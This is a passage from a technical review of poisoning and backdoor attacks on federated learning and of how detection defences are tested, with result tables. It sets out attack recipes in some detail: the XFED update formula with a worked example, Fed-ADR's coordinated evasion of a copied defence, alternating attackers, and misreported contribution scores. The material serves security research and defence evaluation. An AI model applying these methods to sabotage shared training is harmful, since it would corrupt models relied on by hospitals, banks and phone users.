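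Xhemrishi and colleagues simulated 15 clients over 20 rounds and measured detection with the F1 score. The score is 1 if the server flags all malicious clients and no others, and lower if it misses malicious clients or flags honest ones. The table gives averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion images. The single-round column uses FedGT's best round. Cosine similarity is a comparison method that requires access to individual updates.

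| Data set | Malicious clients | FedGT, one round | FedGT, all rounds | Combined method | Cosine similarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| ISIC2019 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| ISIC2019 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
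| ISIC2019 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| ISIC2019 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

With many attackers, the combined method did better than cosine similarity even though it used only group sums. This is because cosine similarity compares each client with the global update, which many attackers can distort. With evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, both methods that used all rounds scored at least 0.96. With a single attacker and unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.36 for the combined method.

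The extra rounds also weaken privacy. Late in training, a client's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so the server can combine sums from different groups in neighbouring rounds almost as if they came from the same round. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave designing groups that prevent this to future work.

### Private contribution scores

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues object to testing groups because each client then hides among fewer others. In their February 2026 paper, they examine how much a score can reveal when the server sees only the sum of all updates. After a round, everyone knows the old and new global models. Each client also knows its own update, so it can build the new model without its update and the old model with only its update added. If all clients have the test data, each can measure what it adds when it joins last and when it joins first. The paper's Fair-Private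 score is based on the average of these two measurements.

In the earlier example with honest clients A and B and attacker M, A adds 25 points when it joins last and 50 when it joins first, for an average of 37.5. M's average is −7.5. These are close to the exact Shapley values of 33.3 for A and −11.7 for M, with only two measurements per client. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues prove that, after rescaling, the scores add up to the model's full value, equal clients get equal scores, and a client that never changes the result gets zero. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of clients, while the number needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each added client.

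But M calculates its own score and can lie about it. The Everybody-Else score, described earlier, is meant to prevent this, but it does not guarantee that a useless client gets nothing. In an example from the paper, a client that adds nothing to any group receives 0.75 out of a total of 3. In the example with A, B and M, the attacker M would get 18% of the total and the honest clients 41% each. Although M still ranks last, a payment scheme based on these scores would pay it for doing harm.

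A client can still raise its share by reporting a lower value. If M reported 0 here instead of the true 125, its share would rise to 50% and it would rank first. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that clients train honestly and lie only about scores, so they don't claim to stop an attacker who also trains dishonestly.

The experiments used four image data sets, three of them medical. With nine clients and uneven data, both new scores ranked clients much as a per-round Shapley value did, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.95, where 1 means the same order. The correlations for leave-one-out were between 0.55 and 0.82. With 15 clients, the correlations for the new scores fell to between 0.84 and 0.87.

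The detection experiment had one of nine clients flip labels and counted how often that client got the lowest score in ten runs. Both scores identified it more often than leave-one-out and cosine similarity did, and almost as often as the Shapley value. The honest clients had evenly distributed data, so the experiment does not test whether the scores can distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

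### The trade between privacy and detection

Supporters of strict secure aggregation argue that clients should not have to trust the server. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues write that revealing individual gradients is "often legally prohibited" in regulated settings. A server that sees only the sum of all clients' updates may still learn something about the data, but it cannot tell whose data they are. On this view, even FedGT reveals too much, because each group sum narrows down which clients the data could have come from.

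Supporters of detection reply that hiding updates protects attackers as well as honest clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues call the conflict between privacy and detection a natural trade-off, because the server must learn more about the clients to compare them. They accept smaller groups to find out who is responsible. This is easier to justify for a few hospitals with a contract between them than for millions of phone owners, who have no say in how the server forms its groups.

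Encryption could ease the conflict by letting the server learn a client's score without seeing its update. Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that cosine similarity is simple enough to calculate on encrypted data. However, ACE's theorem shows that an attacker can match or beat any honest client on this type of score.

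## Whether published evaluations use strong and realistic attackers

A published detection rate depends on which attackers the researchers chose to simulate. Some critics argue that papers give these attackers far more clients and information than anyone could get in practice. Others argue that the attackers use fixed strategies and are tested on easy datasets, so a defence that stops them may fail against a more determined attacker.

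### The case that simulated attackers are too strong

Shejwalkar and colleagues made the first criticism in 2021. They limit the malicious share to 0.1% for attackers who only change data and 0.01% for those who write updates, based on the cost of controlling phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, but would then have to break into every operating system, avoid malware scans and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. For Gboard's roughly one billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million before the other costs. The 25% that some papers assume would cost more than $6 billion. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords. A company insider might reach as many phones through the app, but would probably control the server too.

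They tested these limits with far more clients than most papers simulate. The table gives the global model's accuracy (%) under plain averaging. FEMNIST has 62 classes here, and Purchase contains shopping records in 100 classes.

| Data set | Clients | Picked per round | No attack | 0.1% change data | 0.01% write updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
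| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that the server picks so few clients per round that most rounds include no attacker. But they report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, which makes plain averaging look safer than it is. Under plain averaging, an attacker who writes updates can multiply them by an enormous number and ruin the model the first time the server picks a malicious client. In the FEMNIST test, 0.01% of clients is 3.4, so the server would pick a malicious client about once every 200 rounds, in training that lasted 500 rounds. The 73.4% may therefore be accuracy that the model reached before the attack and then lost.

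In another section, the paper also gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points from changed data and two from malicious updates. It argues that a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company, so even losses of this size are not negligible by its own standard.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack within the proposed limits lowered accuracy by more than about one point. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients writing malicious updates, ten times the proposed limit, accuracy kept rising under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than five points under norm clipping. A company with millions of clients might therefore gain little from a more complicated detector, at least against untargeted attacks, the only kind tested.

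Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, extended the criticism to backdoors. They simulated 100 clients, with ten picked at random each round and no defence. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. Attackers could not enlarge their updates, and clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. Under these conditions, several backdoors that almost always worked in the usual idealised setting became much less reliable. On Texas100, a set of tabular records, one attack remained effective, while three others, including the distributed backdoor, had much lower success rates. On Purchase, the distributed backdoor succeeded often at one of the malicious shares tested, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text.

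One of their arguments overstates how unlikely a sustained attack is. They calculate that if the server picks 10% of clients each round, an attack lasting five rounds has a probability of only $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, but that is the chance of picking one particular client five times in a row. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the server picks at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and the chance that it does so in a given run of five rounds is about 13%.

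### Small groups of companies or hospitals

The argument from cost applies to phones. For groups of up to about 100 organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attackers who poison training data. They simulated 50 organisations, each training on data from many users, some of whom supplied poisoned examples. The attacks had no effect under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few.

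They did not test organisations that write malicious updates, because they consider this impractical. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and keep access throughout training. A member that attacked the others would risk breaching its contract and, if it hacked them, facing criminal charges.

This argument is weaker when the attacker is a member with something to gain, like the bank that uses ACE to inflate its share of the profits. All members normally take part in every round, so random sampling doesn't protect the others. A contract deters cheating only if the group can find out who cheated, which is the purpose of detection. Simulations can't show how often members would try to cheat, because that depends on their incentives.

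### The case that simulated attackers are too weak

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers that propose defences. About 30% tested their defence only on MNIST, and 40% used simple attacks such as label flipping. The review identifies six common pitfalls in experimental setups and uses three existing defences to show that these pitfalls can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

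MNIST is a poor test because a model can learn to recognise digits even when many updates are bad, so an evaluation that uses only MNIST can badly underestimate an attack. *XFED* reports simulations in which the *A Little Is Enough* attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 7 points on MNIST and 39 points on CIFAR-10. Under FLAME, the attack lowered accuracy by 11 points on MNIST and 62 points on CIFAR-10.

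Khan and colleagues built on their 2023 study, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2023 study found that FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model, did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-10. It also found that in about 40% of earlier papers, each client sent a single gradient per round instead of training for several passes, as clients do in FedAvg. Training then takes more rounds and gives an attacker more chances to attack, so a weak test can also make an attack look stronger than it is.

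Defences also benefit when researchers tune them on the test attacks, as with FedGraM's 30% quota, or give them the true share of malicious clients, as with FedLAW. Testing on only mildly uneven data helps them too. Wu and colleagues used a Dirichlet parameter of 1 in their main tests, although honest clients are much harder to recognise at 0.1, where the data are more uneven. The critics used similar settings in their simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues also used 1, and Chen and colleagues used 0.9.

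The two criticisms are compatible because one is mainly about how many clients an attacker controls and the other is about how well the attacker uses them. A test with 0.1% malicious clients can still include an attacker who knows the defence. Khan and colleagues tested skilled attackers but did not restrict how many clients they controlled. By default, 20% of clients were malicious and the attacker could see the honest clients' updates.

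### Attackers who stay consistent or act alone

Most attacks in the standard tests design each round's updates without planning for later rounds. If the attack's direction changes at random, its effects partly cancel. After 100 malicious updates of equal size, random directions typically move the model 10 times the size of one update, while a fixed direction would move it 100 times that size if honest clients didn't counteract it. *PoisonedFL* reduces this cancellation by keeping its fake clients' updates consistent from round to round. Honest clients do counteract the attack, but the model still settles away from its best value instead of fluctuating around it.

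*XFED* removes the need for communication between malicious clients. Each one computes the update $\Delta_h$ it would have sent honestly, then moves it in the opposite direction:

$$\Delta_m=\Delta_h-\mu\,\frac{\Delta_h}{\lVert\Delta_h\rVert}.$$

The client chooses $\mu$ based on how much the global model changed in past rounds. For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median distance from that median. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. Suppose a model has one parameter, and its past changes were 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. The median is 2 and the median distance from it is 1, so $\mu=2+4\times1=6$. A client whose honest update is 2 sends −4. The client needs no information about the defence or other clients' updates.

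The table gives the loss of CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points, from simulations with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and evenly distributed data. Each result compares average accuracy over the last 10% of rounds with and without the attack.

| Defence | *A Little Is Enough* | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | 18.8 | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 38.6 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 22.4 | 3.5 | 21.9 |
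| FLAME | 62.2 | 8.9 | 67.5 |
| FreqFed | 8.3 | 5.3 | 29.9 |
| FoolsGold | 10.9 | 10.6 | 53.6 |
| FLTrust | 8.7 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

XFED did more damage than the other two attacks in most rows, though PoisonedFL was worse for the median. Only FLTrust, which relies on reference data, kept every loss below ten points. *XFED* objects that a server in federated learning should not hold client data, but the server can collect reference data from other sources.

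FLAME's results depend heavily on the test set-up. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, FLAME kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 70% or more against seven untargeted attacks, including *A Little Is Enough*. In this comparison, the same attack lowered its accuracy by 62 points. The share of malicious clients was twice as high, and all 50 clients took part in every round instead of a sample from 500. FedGraM might also do worse under these conditions, but the comparison does not include it or any other defence based on class separation.

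XFED also partly answers the argument that such attacks would cost too much, because malware could infect many phones and attack from each one without a central server to control them. The attacker would still have to take control of each of those phones, and the main tests still assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which would be 200,000 devices in a system with a million clients.

### Attackers who alternate

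*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious clients that decide in each round whether to attack or send an honest update. This defeats any defence that assumes a fixed number of attackers. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each attacks with a probability of one half, ten attack on average, but the number usually varies between about six and 14. Malicious clients that agreed on a schedule could make it zero in one round and 20 in the next. A server that always splits the updates into two groups and rejects the smaller one would reject honest clients whenever nobody attacked.

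Their defence lets the number of rejected updates vary but requires at least two clients that the server knows are honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers, using the directions in which the updates differ most. It then groups nearby points, using the known honest clients to decide how close two points must be and which group to trust. An honest client with unusual data may lie outside this group, so the server generates artificial points around the group's edge and groups everything again. If the artificial points connect the outlying client to the trusted group, the server keeps its update.

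Zhang and colleagues report that the defence worked better than competing defences with both low and high shares of malicious participants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news dataset. The attackers in their tests did not know how the server combined updates. An attacker who knew this could place its updates just outside the trusted group, where the artificial points would help it as much as they help an unusual honest client.

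### Attackers who coordinate

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* describes an attack, Fed-ADR, at the opposite extreme from XFED. Malicious clients send their updates to a server run by the attacker before sending anything to the real one. The attacker's server uses the updates they computed before any manipulation to estimate what honest clients will send. The attacker knows the real server's defence, so the attacker's server can run a copy of it and adjust the malicious updates until they pass. It can also keep a history and give clients different tasks, such as flipping labels or adding noise.

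On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22%, about the level of guessing, even though the server used MUD-HoG, a detector that tracks each client's past gradients. In these simulations, up to 45% of clients were malicious. Success at the highest shares would be weak evidence of a threat to a large network of phones, but it could matter for a small group of organisations.

The same paper proposes a defence that compares each client's update with an estimate based on that client's earlier updates. After finding the attackers, the server uses the stored history to repair the global model. This brought accuracy back to about 90%, with at most a twentieth of the computation needed for retraining. The defence would be more convincing if it had been tested against a version of the attack designed to evade it, since an attacker's server that can copy one defence could copy this one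 too.

### How defences with a memory fare

Storing information from earlier rounds should help a server detect attackers whose updates look normal in any single round, though how much it helps depends on what the server stores. FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent across rounds, did well against several attacks in simulations by Dou and colleagues. But when nobody attacked, its accuracy was 65%, which means it rejected about a third of the honest clients.

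In tests by Jia and colleagues, FLDetector misclassified every client under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, so the malicious clients must have looked more consistent than the honest ones. This is probably because their updates all stay close to the honest average, which varies less than any one client's update. A consistent attack such as PoisonedFL might benefit from the same weakness.

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) propose a reputation system, also called FLARE, that scores each client on its performance, how unusual its updates are and how its behaviour changes over time. The server includes trusted clients fully, gives suspicious ones less weight and excludes untrusted ones. The trust threshold adapts to the progress of training and to recent attacks, and clients can regain trust. Clients add random noise to their updates before sending them, which protects privacy but makes scoring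 harder.

FLARE's designers tested it with an attack of their own, which combines an honest update with artificial values and a small push that stays the same from round to round. The push is meant to be too small to notice in one round. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 100 clients, 5% to 30% of them malicious, they report that FLARE improved robustness by up to 16% over existing defences. This attack is a better test of a defence's memory of past rounds than label flipping, but it comes from the defence's own designers and is aimed mainly at filters that look at one round at a time.

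An average score also doesn't show when a client attacked. Suppose a server gives a client 1 for a good round and 0 for an attack, and the client attacks every fifth round. Its average is 0.8. An honest hospital with rare data might score 0.8 in every round. The server would have to compare their scores round by round to tell them apart, and an attacker who made its updates slightly worse in every round could match the hospital's scores.

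### How the choice of measure can flatter a defence

Wu and colleagues report only the highest accuracy that FedGraM reached in training. A model that reached 72% in round 800 and then fell to 15% for the rest of a 2,000-round run would therefore still score 72%, while averaging over the last 10% of rounds, as *XFED* does, would give 15%. FedGraM's models may not have collapsed like this, but the main results could not reveal it if they had.

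Reporting only the final round can also mislead. If a backdoor succeeded on 90% of triggered inputs in one round and 10% in the next, the published figure would depend on when training stopped. Chen and colleagues therefore report the average success rate and its standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds, which in this example would be 50% and 40 points.

Measuring only the accuracy lost to an attack can make a defence look effective even if it performs badly without an attack. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues without attackers, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 46.9% under Krum and 86.6% under plain averaging. If an attack left Krum's accuracy unchanged, the measured loss would be zero, even though using Krum had already lowered accuracy by about 40 points.

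FedGraM's quota also makes its main tests easier. The server can remove 15 models per round, and it almost never receives more malicious models than that, even at the highest malicious share in those tests, 15%. At 20%, it would receive more than 15 in about one round in 40, and at 30%, in more than four rounds in ten. In those rounds, even a perfect ranking could not remove them all. The main tests therefore show how well FedGraM ranks models when the quota is large enough, but not how it performs when malicious models exceed the quota.

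### What an informative test would include

A useful test would model a specific kind of system. A test for phones could simulate thousands of clients, pick a small random sample each round and vary the malicious share from 0.01% to 1%. A test for hospitals or banks could have ten members that all take part in every round, with one, two or three of them malicious. Results from one setting should not be treated as evidence about the other.

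Researchers should choose the defence's settings before seeing the test attacks, and the server should not know how many attackers there are. They should also run each setting without attackers to measure how much the defence reduces accuracy and how many honest clients it rejects. Norm clipping belongs in the comparison because it takes little compute and did well when attackers were rare.

The attacks should include a fixed one for comparison with earlier papers, one that keeps a steady direction, one that alternates with honest behaviour and one that is trained against the complete defence, ideally by a separate team. If an attack relies on access to the honest clients' updates or the server's reference data, the paper should also report how well it works without that access.

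The data should be harder than MNIST, and the tests should include both mildly and severely uneven splits across clients. At least one honest client should hold most of the examples of a rare class, to test whether the defence rejects that client. The results should cover several repetitions and include average accuracy near the end of training, accuracy on the rare class, the backdoor's success rate, and the share of rounds in which the server rejected each client.

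For FedGraM, such a test could use 10%, 20% and 30% malicious clients, remove one class from the reference images in some runs, and have the attackers behave honestly for the first half of training. The researchers would then track accuracy through the last round and count how many of the 15 models removed each time were malicious.
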